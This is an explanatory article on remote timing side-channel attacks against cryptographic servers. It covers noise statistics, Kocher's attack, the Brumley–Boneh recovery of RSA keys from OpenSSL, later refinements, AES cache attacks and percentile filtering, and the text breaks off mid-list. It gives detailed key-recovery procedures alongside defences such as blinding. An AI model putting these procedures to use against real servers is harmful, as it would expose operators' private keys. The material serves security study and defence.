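# Remote network timing attacks on cryptographic servers

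## What a remote timing attack measures and why it needs many samples

In a remote timing attack, an attacker learns a secret that a server holds by measuring, over a network, how long the server takes to answer. The attacker sends requests that any client may send and compares how long the replies take, without breaking into the machine or defeating its encryption mathematically. If the secret affects the time the server spends on a request, even by a millionth of a second, the measurements contain information about the secret. Researchers have recovered the private keys of web servers in this way since 2003, and since 2024 they have applied the same measurement to services that run language models.

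Timing attacks are side-channel attacks, which use a by-product of a computation, such as its duration, power consumption or radio emissions, instead of its output. Measuring power or radio emissions usually requires special equipment and physical access to the device, while an attacker can measure timing with a clock and a network connection.

### The attacker and the server

*Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* (Crosby, Riedi and Wallach, 2007) considers the simplest case, in which an attacker can send a server two different requests, and whether they take the same time depends on a secret. The attacker knows everything else about the machine, including its hardware and software. On a login page, for example, the secret could be who has an account. Some servers look up the username first and process the password only if the name exists, so they reject unknown names sooner.

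Attackers differ in how close they can get to the server. The closest can run a program on the same machine, as when a hosting company runs two customers' websites on one computer and the administrator of one site times the other. Brumley and Boneh consider that case in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, the 2003 paper that first demonstrated extracting a key from a web server. They also measure from another building on their campus, with three routers and several switches in between. An attacker on the same switch as the server has a shorter path, and one on the open Internet may be across an ocean.

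An attacker's distance from the server is separate from what the attacker can do to network traffic. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) calls attackers passive if they only read packets and active if they also write them. It also distinguishes attackers on the path between two parties, who can read, change or delete traffic, from attackers off it. Most remote timing attacks need very little of this access. The attacker opens an ordinary connection, sends requests and times the replies, without reading or changing anyone else's traffic. Some attacks target another person's connection, and these usually require the attacker to be on the path and alter that person's packets before they reach the server.

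*Queuing for Secrets* (Bozzolan, Olliaro and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious web pages that make a visitor's browser send requests to a different site and time the replies. A profile page often takes longer to produce than a refusal, so the response time shows whether the visitor is logged in, which is itself sensitive if the site belongs to an HIV clinic.

### What a response time consists of

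The attacker wants to know the processing time, which is the time the server spends computing the answer. What the attacker can measure is the response time, from sending the request to receiving the reply. Crosby and colleagues connect the two with a simple model:

response time = processing time + propagation time + jitter

Propagation time is the constant part of the delay. Jitter is the part that varies from one request to the next because of queues in routers, other work on the server, and interruptions on the attacker's own computer. Crosby and colleagues count the average of these varying delays as propagation time, so jitter can be positive or negative and averages zero. Their full equation also multiplies the processing time by a correction for clocks that run at slightly different speeds, but leaving it out changes a timing difference by only about 1%, which doesn't matter to an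 attacker.

Suppose request A has processing time *t*<sub>A</sub> and request B has *t*<sub>B</sub>, with the same propagation time *b* and jitter *e*<sub>A</sub> and *e*<sub>B</sub>. Subtracting one response time from the other gives

(*t*<sub>A</sub> + *b* + *e*<sub>A</sub>) − (*t*<sub>B</sub> + *b* + *e*<sub>B</sub>) = (*t*<sub>A</sub> − *t*<sub>B</sub>) + (*e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub>)

and *b* has dropped out. A server 80 milliseconds away exposes exactly the same difference as a server in the next room, provided the 80 milliseconds stay put, and the attacker never has to know the figure. Long routes hurt the attacker only in so far as they add jitter. A change of route halfway through is more troublesome, because the shift in *b* can pass for a difference between A and B if all the A requests went out first. Sending the two kinds alternately or in random order guards against that.

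### How many samples the attacker needs

If the difference in processing time (the timing signal, Δ) is 1 microsecond (µs) and the standard deviation of the jitter (σ) is 100 µs, one sample of each request is almost useless. Assuming the jitter follows a bell curve, the slower request produces the longer response time in only about 50.3% of pairs.

Averaging reduces the noise slowly. The mean of *n* independent samples, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/*n*, so the difference between two such means has variance 2σ²/*n* and standard deviation σ√(2/*n*). The attacker picks a threshold and concludes that the processing times differ if the gap between the two means exceeds it. This test can report a difference that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

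- If there is no real difference, jitter alone may push the result over the threshold. To keep the chance of this at a chosen level, the threshold must lie *z*<sub>1</sub> standard deviations above zero.
- If the difference is real, jitter may pull the result below the threshold. To limit that chance as well, the threshold must lie *z*<sub>2</sub> standard deviations below Δ.

Both conditions hold together when Δ = (*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>) σ√(2/*n*). Solving for *n* gives the number of samples for each of the two requests:

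*n* = 2(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)² σ² / Δ²

For a 5% chance of each error, both *z* values are 1.645. With σ = 100 µs and Δ = 1 µs, the attacker needs about 216,000 samples per class, or 433,000 requests in total, and the threshold is 0.5 µs. At 100 requests per second, this takes a little over 70 minutes. Halving Δ to 0.5 µs quadruples the count to about 866,000 per class. These figures assume the attacker knows which request would be slower. Otherwise, *z*<sub>1</sub> rises to 1.960 and the count for Δ = 1 µs rises to about 260,000 per class.

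Medical researchers plan trials with the same formula. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) works through an imaginary trial in which 33 patients per group are enough to detect an expected fall in blood pressure of 0.7 standard deviations, with a 20% chance of missing it. The timing signal in the example above is 0.01 standard deviations, which is 70 times smaller, and the square of that ratio accounts for nearly all of the gap between 33 and 216,000.

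A jitter of 100 µs is a little optimistic for an attacker who simply averages the measurements, though better filters than the mean exist. *Prime+Probe 1, JavaScript 0* (2021) reports standard deviations of 170 µs within one university's network and 780 µs between Israel and Michigan. With these standard deviations, the formula gives the following sample counts per class, again with 5% error each way.

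| Standard deviation of jitter | Signal of 10 µs | Signal of 1 µs | Signal of 0.1 µs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 µs | 2,200 | 216,000 | 22 million |
| 170 µs | 6,300 | 626,000 | 63 million |
| 780 µs | 132,000 | 13 million | 1.3 billion |

In *SILENT*, Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues (2025) timed a deliberately leaky login page from four places. Their statistical test needed about 1,500 samples on the server's own machine, 1,200 on the local network and 7,000 over a nearby wide-area connection. From another continent, the first 10,000 measurements were too noisy even to plan the attack, so they used the signal size measured on the server's machine to estimate that the test would need 396,562 samples. That is roughly 400 times the estimate for the server's machine, implying noise about 20 times as large. The local network's small advantage over the server's machine probably means little, because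 the measuring program was a simple one written in Python.

The formula assumes independent samples, but Dunsche and colleagues point out that each measurement can disturb the next by changing the contents of the processor's caches or the speed at which it runs. When successive samples resemble one another, the usual estimate of the variance is too small, and a test finds differences that do not exist. Dunsche's team traces one false alarm in the cryptographic library mbedTLS to this cause.

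The formula also requires the variance to be finite and, in practice, modest. Response times have a long tail of very late replies, and a few of these can dominate σ², so later attackers mostly replaced the mean with filters that use the faster replies.

Finally, conditions must hold steady while the attacker measures. Bozzolan and colleagues timed logged-in and logged-out requests to their own installation of WordPress, a common website program. At 40% load, the two sets of times were better separated with 100 observations than with 16. At 70% load, they still overlapped heavily with 100. Bozzolan and colleagues take this as a limit of attacks that use raw response times. It is a limit at 100 observations, but a heavy, steady load mainly raises σ, and so the number of samples the attacker needs. A load that drifts during the measurement does more damage, because the samples no longer come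 from one distribution.

### Keys, handshakes and oracles

Most of these attacks target cryptographic keys. Public-key cryptography uses keys in pairs. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The holder can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. RSA, a widely used scheme, supports both encryption and signing. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds one of the primes can calculate the private key. Attackers time the long computation that uses the private key to decrypt or sign.

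A message authentication code (MAC) protects against tampering. The sender computes a short tag from the message and a key that both sides share, and the receiver computes it again and rejects the message if the two tags differ.

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the successor to SSL, combines these tools to protect web traffic. A connection begins with a handshake, which Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* specifies for the current version. The client and server normally each send a fresh public value, and both derive shared keys from the two values. The server then sends a certificate containing its public key, a signature over the whole handshake to prove that it has the matching private key, and a MAC over the handshake. After that, the two sides exchange data in separately protected pieces called records.

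Older versions of TLS also allowed another way to start a connection, which version 1.3 removed. The client encrypted a random value with the server's RSA key and sent it to the server, which decrypted it. A dishonest client could send any number instead. The server would decrypt the number, get an invalid result, and return an error message. Brumley and Boneh did not need to see the decrypted result, because the time between sending the number and receiving a reply gave them a sample.

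A server that an attacker can use like this is called an oracle, because its behaviour, here its timing, reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question about the secret. For RSA, the attacker can usefully ask whether the smaller secret prime is above or below a chosen number. Each answer halves the remaining range, and the attacker uses it to choose the next number. For a 1024-bit RSA key, about 256 answers are enough, because the attacker can then compute the rest of the prime with a known algebraic method.

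At 433,000 requests per answer, 256 answers take 111 million requests. A 5% error rate is also too high, because the chance of getting all 256 answers right would be about two in a million. Cutting both error rates to 0.1% raises that chance to 77% but takes about three and a half times as many requests per answer. Attackers can greatly reduce the number of requests by noticing wrong answers later and going back, or by finding requests that produce a larger signal.

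### Kocher's attack and the supposed safety of servers

In December 1995 the cryptographer Paul Kocher posted *Timing cryptanalysis of RSA, DH, DSS* to the cypherpunks mailing list, announcing that an attacker could find secret keys by measuring how long a system takes to process messages. His full account, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), starts with the operation at the centre of RSA and of Diffie-Hellman, a method for agreeing on a shared key. The computer raises a known number *y* to a secret power and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. A simple program works through the bits of the secret power in turn, squaring an intermediate value for every bit and also multiplying by *y* when the bit is 1.

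The duration of that multiplication varies slightly with *y*. An attacker who already knows the first few bits can repeat the computation up to that point for each recorded *y* and calculate how long the next multiplication would take. The attacker then guesses that the next bit is 1 and subtracts the calculated times from the measured totals. The spread of the totals shrinks if the guess is correct, because the subtraction removes a real source of variation, and grows if the guess is wrong, because the subtraction adds variation. The attacker can use the same measurements for every bit, and will soon notice a mistake because no later guess reduces the spread.

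Kocher tried this on a 120 MHz Pentium with RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit. A whole operation took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 235 microseconds. With 250 timings, the correct step gave the smaller spread in 88.5% of trials. These measurements were made locally, with no network involved. Kocher noted that an eavesdropper could collect the timings passively by recording the messages a target received and how long it took to respond.

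Much RSA software used the Chinese remainder theorem as a shortcut, doing the calculation separately for each of the two primes, which defeats this attack. Kocher sketched another attack for such software, using numbers chosen close to one of the primes. In RSAREF, the first step took an average of 42.1 µs for numbers below the prime and 73.9 µs for numbers above it. With jitter of 100 µs, detecting a difference of that size would take only about 214 samples from each group. But in 1996 the attack on this kind of RSA was still theoretical.

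Kocher also considered adding random delays, but found this defence weak because the number of samples an attacker needs grows only as the square of the noise. If 1,000 timings break a system whose timings vary by 10 milliseconds, a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises the number needed to 10 million. Kocher thought this was more than most attackers could gather, but still not an adequate margin. The better remedy was blinding, which multiplies the input by a random number before the private-key operation and corrects the result afterwards, so the attacker doesn't know which value the computer is processing.

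For several years attackers applied these ideas only to smartcards and similar devices. According to Brumley and Boneh, people generally believed before their 2003 paper that web servers were safe because the many other processes running on them masked decryption times, and that the usual fast forms of RSA were safe as well. Kocher's arithmetic casts doubt on the first belief, because other processes in effect add a random delay, which increases the number of samples an attacker needs but doesn't remove the signal. However, nobody had yet shown that an attacker could collect enough samples, and programmers acted on the belief. The libraries libgcrypt and Cryptlib had no defence against timing attacks. OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source SSL library, offered one as an option, but the Apache web server's standard SSL module left it switched off.

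## 1996 to 2007: Recovering an RSA key from an OpenSSL server

Kocher's attack failed against RSA software that used the Chinese remainder theorem. In 1996 Kocher wrote that nobody yet knew whether timing could expose the two exponentiations such software performs. Werner Schindler, of Germany's federal information security agency, showed in 2000 that it could. With no measurement error and the simplest exponentiation program, Schindler's attack needed about 300 timings to factor a 1024-bit RSA modulus. Neither attack worked in practice on OpenSSL, which used faster and more complicated arithmetic. Brumley and Boneh adapted Schindler's idea to OpenSSL in 2003 and recovered 1024-bit keys with about 1.4 million queries.

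### How OpenSSL decrypted

Let *N* be the RSA modulus, *p* and *q* its secret prime factors, *e* the public exponent and *d* the private one. To decrypt a ciphertext *c*, the server computes *c*<sup>*d*</sup> mod *N*, the remainder when *c* to the power *d* is divided by *N*. With the Chinese remainder theorem, OpenSSL did this in two steps:

1. Compute *m*<sub>1</sub> = *c*<sup>*d*<sub>1</sub></sup> mod *p* and *m*<sub>2</sub> = *c*<sup>*d*<sub>2</sub></sup> mod *q*, where *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are shorter exponents worked out from *d* in advance.
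2. Combine *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> into the one number below *N* that leaves those two remainders.

Calculating modulo the secret primes *p* and *q* separately is up to four times as fast as calculating modulo their product, because the numbers are half as long, 512 bits each for a 1024-bit key. Kocher's attack fails against this method because an attacker who doesn't know *p* or *q* can't repeat the server's calculation and predict how long each step takes. However, the duration now depends on how the input compares with the secret primes.

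Each exponentiation is a long series of squarings and multiplications. OpenSSL used a method called sliding windows, which handles about five bits of the exponent at a time. For an input *g*, the program first builds a table of the odd powers *g*, *g*³, *g*⁵ and so on up to *g*³¹. It then squares an intermediate result once for every bit of the exponent and now and then multiplies it by an entry from the table. Few of these multiplications use *g* itself. For a window of *w* bits the expected number is

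log<sub>2</sub> *d* / (2<sup>*w*−1</sup>(*w* + 1))

which comes to 5.3 for a 512-bit exponent and a window of five. A program that took the exponent bit by bit would multiply by *g* about 256 times. This is a large part of the reason why the attack on OpenSSL takes around a million queries and Schindler's ideal case takes a few hundred.

### Two effects that work against each other

Dividing large numbers is slow, so OpenSSL used a method that Peter Montgomery published in 1985. It replaces division by *q* with division by *R*, a power of 2 (here 2<sup>512</sup>), which a computer can do very quickly. The program first converts every number *x* to *xR* mod *q*. When it multiplies two converted numbers *aR* and *bR* and divides the product by *R*, it gets *abR*, the converted form of *ab*, so it can keep multiplying without converting back. Sometimes the result of a step is larger than *q*,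 and the program must subtract *q* once, which is called an extra reduction.

Schindler calculated how often it happens when the program multiplies by *g* (where *g* is already in converted form):

Pr[extra reduction] = (*g* mod *q*) / 2*R*

If *g* is just below *q*, the remainder *g* mod *q* is almost as large as *q*. Since *q* lies between *R*/2 and *R*, each multiplication by *g* then has a 25% to 50% chance of an extra reduction. If *g* is just above *q*, the remainder is close to zero and these multiplications almost never need one. Squarings also cause extra reductions, but at a rate that doesn't depend on *g*. Over 5.3 multiplications, an input just below *q* therefore causes on average between 1.3 and 2.7 more extra reductions than an input just above it.

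The second effect comes from the multiplication routine. The test machine stored a 512-bit number as 16 words of 32 bits. To multiply two numbers with the same word count, OpenSSL used Karatsuba's method, which splits each number in half and does three half-size multiplications instead of the ordinary method's four. Its running time grows as *n*<sup>1.58</sup> for numbers of *n* words. When the word counts differed, OpenSSL used ordinary multiplication, which takes time proportional to *nm* for numbers of *n* and *m* words and is usually slower. An input just above *q* leaves a small remainder with fewer than 16 words, so OpenSSL used the ordinary method for it.

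| | Input just below *q* | Input just above *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reductions | Frequent, so slower | Almost none, so faster |
| Multiplication routine | Karatsuba, so faster | Ordinary, so slower |

Either effect alone would reveal the position of *q*, but the two partly cancel, so the attacker can't assume that crossing *q* always makes decryption faster or always makes it slower.

### Searching for *q* bit by bit

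The attack is a binary search for *q*, the smaller prime. The attacker begins by timing decryptions for every combination of the top two or three bits. The times show two peaks, one at each prime, and the lower one marks *q*. After that, each round of the search finds one more bit:

1. The attacker takes *g*, which consists of the bits of *q* found so far followed by zeros. This number is below *q*.
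2. The attacker forms *g*<sub>hi</sub> by changing the next bit of *g* to 1. If that bit of *q* is 1, both numbers are below *q*. If it is 0, *q* lies between them.
3. The attacker multiplies each number by *R*<sup>−1</sup> mod *N* and sends the results to the server as ciphertexts. The server's conversion to Montgomery form multiplies them by *R* again, so it ends up calculating with *g* and *g*<sub>hi</sub> themselves. Both *R* and *N* are public.
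4. The attacker compares the two decryption times. A large difference in either direction means that the bit is 0, and a small one that it is 1. Differences from earlier rounds show what counts as large.

The attacker delivers these ciphertexts through the SSL handshake and times the error messages.

Brumley and Boneh ignored the sign of the difference because it changes during the search. When bit number *i* of *q* is 0, *g*<sub>hi</sub> exceeds *q* by at most 2<sup>512−*i*</sup>. For the first 32 bits or so, this excess can fill all 16 words, so OpenSSL uses Karatsuba's method for both inputs and only the extra reductions differ. Decrypting *g* then takes longer than decrypting *g*<sub>hi</sub>. From about bit 32, the excess is a word shorter, so OpenSSL uses ordinary multiplication for *g*<sub>hi</sub>, which becomes slower to decrypt than *g*. But ordinary multiplication takes less time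 as the excess shrinks further, and eventually the sign reverses again. Brumley and Boneh plotted results for three keys, and this second reversal came at bit 224 for one and bit 191 for the other two.

The two effects nearly cancel around a reversal, which probably explains why bits 190 to 220 of the third key were hard to read. Taking twice as many measurements for those bits solved the problem.

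Once the attacker has 256 bits of *q*, they compute the rest with an algorithm Don Coppersmith published in 1997 for finding small solutions to polynomial equations. They then divide *N* by *q* to get *p*, and compute the private exponent, which is the inverse of *e* modulo (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

### Why each bit takes 5,600 queries

With so few multiplications by *g*, the number of extra reductions for any one *g* may be far from its expected value. Sending the same *g* again doesn't help, because the server repeats the same calculation. The attacker therefore also times *g* + 1, *g* + 2 and so on, 400 values in all, and adds up the times. These values are all practically the same distance from *q*, so their individual deviations average out over the sum while the difference caused by *q* accumulates.

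To reduce noise from the network and the server, Brumley and Boneh sent each ciphertext seven times and kept the median response time, an early and simple percentile filter. In their tests, five samples were enough to bring the variation of the median below 20,000 processor cycles, or about 8 µs.

The total for a key is

2 values (*g* and *g*<sub>hi</sub>) × 400 neighbours × 7 samples × 256 bits = 1,433,600 queries

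and a typical attack took about two hours. That is 5 milliseconds per query, roughly the time the 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 needed for one decryption, so the speed of the server set the pace. Brumley and Boneh fixed these settings for most of their experiments. An attacker who adjusted the number of neighbours from bit to bit could manage with fewer queries.

### Through a switch and across a campus

The first runs put the attacking program on the same machine as a test server that only decrypted numbers and replied. The attacking program measured time with the processor's cycle counter, which ticked 2.4 billion times a second and which any ordinary program may read. Brumley and Boneh then put the attacker and the server on separate computers joined by one network switch. The timing differences were about as large as before, because repeated sampling removed most of the network's noise.

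They also attacked two real applications through the switch: the Apache web server with its standard SSL module, and stunnel, a program that wraps other network connections in SSL. All three servers used the same OpenSSL code, but Apache showed a larger timing difference than stunnel or the bare test server, so attacking it took fewer queries. The attack also worked on Apache across the campus network, through three routers and over about half a mile.

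From these runs Brumley and Boneh concluded that a difference of about 1 ms between bits that are 0 and bits that are 1 is enough for the attack, so networks with less than 1 ms of variance are vulnerable. CERT, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, repeated this condition in its public warning. But the 1 ms is the difference between two sums over 400 ciphertexts each, so the timing signal per ciphertext is only about 2.5 µs, or 0.05% of the decryption time. A network whose delays vary by just under 1 ms meets the condition but would hide this signal at the settings described above.

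Measurements in the 2005 journal version of the paper allow a better estimate. Brumley and Boneh repeatedly decrypted one constant value, took the median of seven samples each time, and recorded how much the medians varied. If the errors are independent, the noise in the difference between two sums of 400 medians is √800, or about 28, times the noise in a single median. Differences were typically 2 to 10 million cycles, or 0.8 to 4.2 ms.

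| Setting | Standard deviation of one median | Implied noise in the comparison | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same machine | 23 µs | 0.6 ms | Key recovered |
| Lightly loaded server | 35 µs | 1.0 ms | About 77% of *q* correct |
| Wireless network | 1,430 µs | 41 ms | Failed |

The load in the second row was equivalent to a website with about 10,000 hits a day. Brumley and Boneh counted this attack as a success, although an attacker would still have to find and correct the wrong bits before using Coppersmith's algorithm. They noted that load disturbs only the few decryptions that compete with another task, and taking the median mostly removes their effect. Network noise, however, affects every measurement. With the usual settings, the attack recovered only about 30% of the bits over the network between Stanford and Carnegie Mellon University. It remained an open question whether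 better filtering could make such an attack work across the Internet.

### Sensitivity to small changes in the code

A signal of 0.05% is small enough for unrelated details of a program to alter it. Brumley and Boneh compared two versions of a program that timed local decryptions. The only difference was six extra instructions in one version, which did nothing except shift the position of the code after them, including OpenSSL's. At bit 30, the measured difference fell from 6.3 million cycles to 2.4 million. At bit 32, it changed from −5.4 million to +1.3 million. The difference in the number of instructions executed at bit 32 changed much less, and was about −14 million in one version and −13 million in the other. Profiling found no single cause, but two of the main factors were the processor's caches and the instructions it had started on a wrong guess.

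When Brumley and Boneh compiled OpenSSL without optimisation, the choice of multiplication routine no longer affected the results, and the two effects stopped cancelling each other. They could then recover a key with fewer than 359,000 queries, which is consistent with using 100 neighbours per value instead of 400. In another test, they changed OpenSSL to store two constants instead of recalculating them at every decryption. The OpenSSL developers accepted this harmless improvement, which made the timing difference smaller.

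Other changes could also make the leak larger. A developer who times a library and finds no leak may introduce one with the next patch, and a user who installs a precompiled library can hardly tell how vulnerable it is. Brumley and Boneh therefore advised developers to rely on changing the algorithm rather than on timing tests.

### Blinding and its alternatives

They preferred blinding as the algorithmic defence. For each ciphertext *g*, the server picks a new random number *r* and decrypts *x* = *r*<sup>*e*</sup>*g* mod *N* instead of *g*. Raising to the power *d* undoes raising to the power *e*, so the result is *r* times the correct answer, and the server divides by *r*. The attack revealed no usable timing difference against Apache with blinding switched on.

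Blinding needs a good source of random numbers and slows decryption by 2% to 10%. Much of the extra time can come from computing the inverse of *r*, but Kocher had suggested a shortcut in 1996. The server keeps a matching pair of numbers, one for blinding the input and one for correcting the output, and squares both before each decryption. The squared numbers still match, and updating and blinding together take only two squarings and two multiplications. Kocher also warned that blinding doesn't provably prevent timing attacks. The average duration still shows roughly how many bits of the exponent are 1, although this is far too little information to find the key. Blinding also doesn't protect what the server does with the decrypted message afterwards, which later attacks exploited.

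Brumley and Boneh considered two alternatives and ranked both below blinding:

- **Arithmetic that doesn't depend on the input.** The program would always use the same multiplication routine and always perform the extra subtraction, throwing the result away when it wasn't needed. Brumley and Boneh thought such code hard to write and maintain. A compiler, for example, may notice that nothing uses the result of a dummy subtraction and remove it.
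- **Rounding up durations.** The server would hold back each answer until a fixed interval had passed. To hide everything, every decryption has to take as long as the slowest possible one, which the 2005 version of the paper calls inefficient.

Opinion has since moved towards the first alternative. Brumley (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of what programmers and researchers mean by "constant time", describes constant-time programming as the primary defence against timing attacks on cryptographic software. (The author is Billy Bob Brumley, not the David Brumley of the 2003 attack.)

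In 2003, though, library developers could add blinding without rewriting their arithmetic. OpenSSL's advisory of 17 March, *Timing-based attacks on RSA keys* (2003), came with a patch that turned on the library's existing blinding option by default. According to the advisory, most applications ran without blinding because OpenSSL gave them no easy way to enable it for SSL connections. The developers put the slowdown at "a few percent". Versions 0.9.7b and 0.9.6j included the change.

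Vendor statements collected by CERT show that many other products had the same weakness. The Crypto++ library added blinding in version 5.1, and libgcrypt's developers started work on it. OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program, adopted blinding as a precaution, although there was no evidence that its protocol was vulnerable. SSH Communications Security explained why many uses of RSA were safe from this attack. When a server signs a message, it normally first computes a hash, a short digest that the attacker can't steer towards a chosen number. The attack needs a server that decrypts numbers the attacker chooses and keeps accepting connections from a client whose handshakes fail hundreds of thousands of times.

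### A tenfold improvement in 2005

In *Improving Brumley and Boneh Timing Attack on Unprotected SSL Implementations* (2005), Acıiçmez, Schindler and Koç cut the number of queries by a factor of more than ten. They attacked OpenSSL 0.9.7e with blinding turned off, because blinding defeats their attack too.

Acıiçmez and colleagues made their main gain by exploiting the multiplications that build the table of odd powers. Decrypting one ciphertext takes about 1,254 Montgomery operations, and by their count Brumley and Boneh could use information from only 6.2 of these on average. To build the table for *q*, the program starts from *g* and multiplies by *g*² fifteen times. The new attack therefore sent inputs whose squares lay close to *q*, using the square roots of the values that Brumley and Boneh would have chosen. This raised the number of useful multiplications from 6.2 to 15, making the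 signal 2.4 times as strong. The number of samples needed falls with the square of the signal, so this change alone should reduce the queries by a factor of about 5.8.

They nearly halved the remainder by keeping old measurements. Each round of a binary search moves only one end of the interval that contains *q*, so the attacker can reuse the timings for the other end.

Acıiçmez and colleagues also stopped measuring as soon as the answer was clear. Brumley and Boneh added up a fixed number of differences for every bit, whereas Acıiçmez and colleagues used only the sign of each difference. Both signs are about equally common if the bit is 1, but around 70% of the differences share the same sign for most of the search if the bit is 0. The attacker decides on 0 once one sign leads by a set margin, or on 1 if neither reaches that margin within a set number of measurements. For bits 64 to 95,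 a margin of 17 and a limit of 67 gave the right answer 95% of the time. The expected number of differences needed to recognise a 0 was about 40.

The earliest bits were much harder, because there only the extra reductions produce a signal. Reaching 95% accuracy for bits 5 to 31 took a limit of 1,850. The measured differences per ciphertext, on a 3.06 GHz machine, show how much more the multiplication routine contributed:

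| Bits of *q* | Brumley and Boneh's method | 2005 method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 31 | 0.27 µs | 0.70 µs |
| 96 to 127 | 5.0 µs | 12.2 µs |
| 224 to 245 | 7.5 µs | 6.3 µs |

To catch mistakes, the attacker occasionally repeats a decision with slightly different end points. The result should stay the same if the interval contains *q*, so the attacker goes back if it changes. With this check, Acıiçmez and colleagues recovered bits 5 to 245 of every key they attacked. The few remaining bits were left to the older method or to trial and error.

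Acıiçmez and colleagues recovered one key with 47,674 queries. That is a thirtieth of Brumley and Boneh's 1,433,600 and between a seventh and an eighth of their best result of 359,000, but the machines and compiler settings differed. The reasoning behind the claimed tenfold gain supports it better than this comparison does. The stronger signal contributes a factor of 5.8 and reusing measurements contributes almost 2, and stopping early adds a further gain. All of these runs were on a single machine. Acıiçmez and colleagues expected that a network attacker could compensate for the added noise with more samples, though they accepted that an attack that works locally may be impractical over a network.

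### Early attempts on AES

Early work on AES shows that RSA was an unusually good target. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the usual cipher for bulk data and uses one key that both sides share. Many programs then implemented it with tables in memory, looking up entries at positions that depend on the key and the data. A lookup takes longer when the entry isn't in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Daniel J. Bernstein used this in 2005 to recover an AES key from a server. Bernstein first recorded how the average encryption time varied with each byte of the input on a similar machine with a known key, and then looked for the same pattern, shifted by the unknown key, in the server's timings. According to *AES cache timing attack* (Bernstein, 2005), a message to a cryptography mailing list, this gave 105 of the key's 128 bits. Bernstein found the rest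 by testing the 2<sup>23</sup> (about 8 million) remaining keys against one known pair of plaintext and ciphertext.

People on the list disagreed about how realistic this was. Peter Gutmann, who wrote Cryptlib, objected that Bernstein had written the server specially to encrypt whatever the attacker sent. Finney (2005), in *AES cache timing attack*, disputed this after reading the server's code. The server encrypted the random data it received, but the only ciphertext it returned was the encryption of a block of zeros.

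More important for a remote attack, that server read its own clock before and after the encryption and included both readings in its reply. These gave the attacker the processing time without network jitter. The leak would still exist without those readings, but the attacker would need many more samples, and the demonstration does not show how many.

Acıiçmez, Schindler and Koç (2006), in *Cache Based Remote Timing Attack on the AES*, criticised earlier cache attacks for not being realistically remote and proposed one that was meant to be. The attack requires a server that is also running other programs, which push the AES tables out of the cache between encryptions. They tested it over the loopback interface, through which a computer sends network traffic to itself. Crosby and colleagues estimated that the attack needed about 10<sup>11</sup> encryptions to pick out the correct key among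 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, alternatives. At 10,000 encryptions a second, that would take nearly four months, even without a network in between.

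## 2004 to 2009: How small a time difference survives network jitter

Brumley and Boneh's attack failed between Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, either because the Internet was too noisy for timing attacks or because the median of seven samples was a poor filter. Crosby and colleagues measured the smallest difference in processing time that an attacker can detect with a reasonable number of samples. They collected their data in 2004 and 2005 and published the final article in January 2009. Its abstract gives this difference as 15 to 100 µs across the Internet and 100 ns on a local network.

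### A server that waits as long as the client asks

Crosby and colleagues used a test server that did no cryptography. A client sent it one packet stating how long to wait, the server waited that long and replied, and the client recorded the response time. The packets used UDP, a protocol that sends data without first opening a connection. Because the researchers knew every processing time, they could check whether a method of analysis gave the right answer, which an attacker facing a real server can't do.

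The clients requested 46 different waiting times, from 100 ns to 8 ms, in random order. They sent one request at a time, with a random pause averaging 20 ms between requests to keep client and server from synchronizing. Eight clients were on the local network. The others were PlanetLab hosts, computers around the world that researchers shared for network experiments.

| Dataset | Date | Hosts at start | Hosts at end | Measurements | Most samples per host and waiting time |
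|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | February 2004 | 8 | 8 | 9.0 million | 27,000 |
| Internet A | March 2004 | 75 | 51 | 112.5 million | 40,000 |
| Internet B | January–February 2005 | 103 | 37 | 85.6 million | 30,000 |
| Internet C | March 2005 | 136 | 91 | 68.4 million | 13,500 |
| Internet D | March 2005 | 124 | 3 | 179.6 million | 68,000 |

This comes to about 455 million measurements. PlanetLab machines failed often, and a restarted machine couldn't rejoin the experiment because its clock calibration no longer matched. Only three hosts in dataset D lasted to the end, so some of the others contributed far fewer samples. Even so, most of the Internet results below come from dataset D.

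### Why low percentiles work better than the mean, median or minimum

For one host in dataset D, Crosby and colleagues plotted 66,000 response times for a waiting time of 1 ms. The distribution had two peaks and a long tail of slow responses, quite unlike a bell curve. The response times were closest together at about 52 ms, between the 5th and 15th percentiles.

To find the *i*-th percentile of *N* samples, the attacker sorts them and takes the one at position *iN*/100, rounded down. The 50th percentile is the median, and the 0th is the minimum. How precisely a percentile can be measured depends on how crowded the samples are around it. For large *N*, its standard deviation is approximately

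√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) / *f*

where *p* is the percentile as a fraction (0.1 for the 10th) and *f* is the density, the share of all samples per microsecond at that point. In a crowded part of the distribution, a few samples more or less below the percentile hardly move it. In a sparse part, they move it a long way.

The median of the Internet measurements fell in a sparse part of the distribution, well above the cluster of fast replies. The mean was no better, because it includes the whole tail. Percentiles above the 10th were very noisy on the Internet, and Crosby and colleagues estimated that 75% or more of the measurements may be too noisy for detecting small time differences.

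The minimum also performed poorly, which was more surprising because network devices can only add delay, so the fastest reply should be the least noisy. For one local client, 39% of the samples fell within a 2 µs window, but the fastest reply came about 4 µs earlier. The minimum therefore depends on whether a set of samples includes one of these rare fast replies. In all four Internet datasets, noise increased from the 1st percentile down towards the minimum, which had several times the error of the best percentile.

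To compare filters, Crosby and colleagues reduced the samples for each waiting time to one value and fitted a straight line through the 46 results. They used the typical distance from the line as a measure of the noise that the filter had failed to remove. (They call this "unfiltered jitter"; "residual noise" is clearer.) They tried several hundred filters of four kinds:

- a single percentile;
- the middle of the window in which the samples lie closest together;
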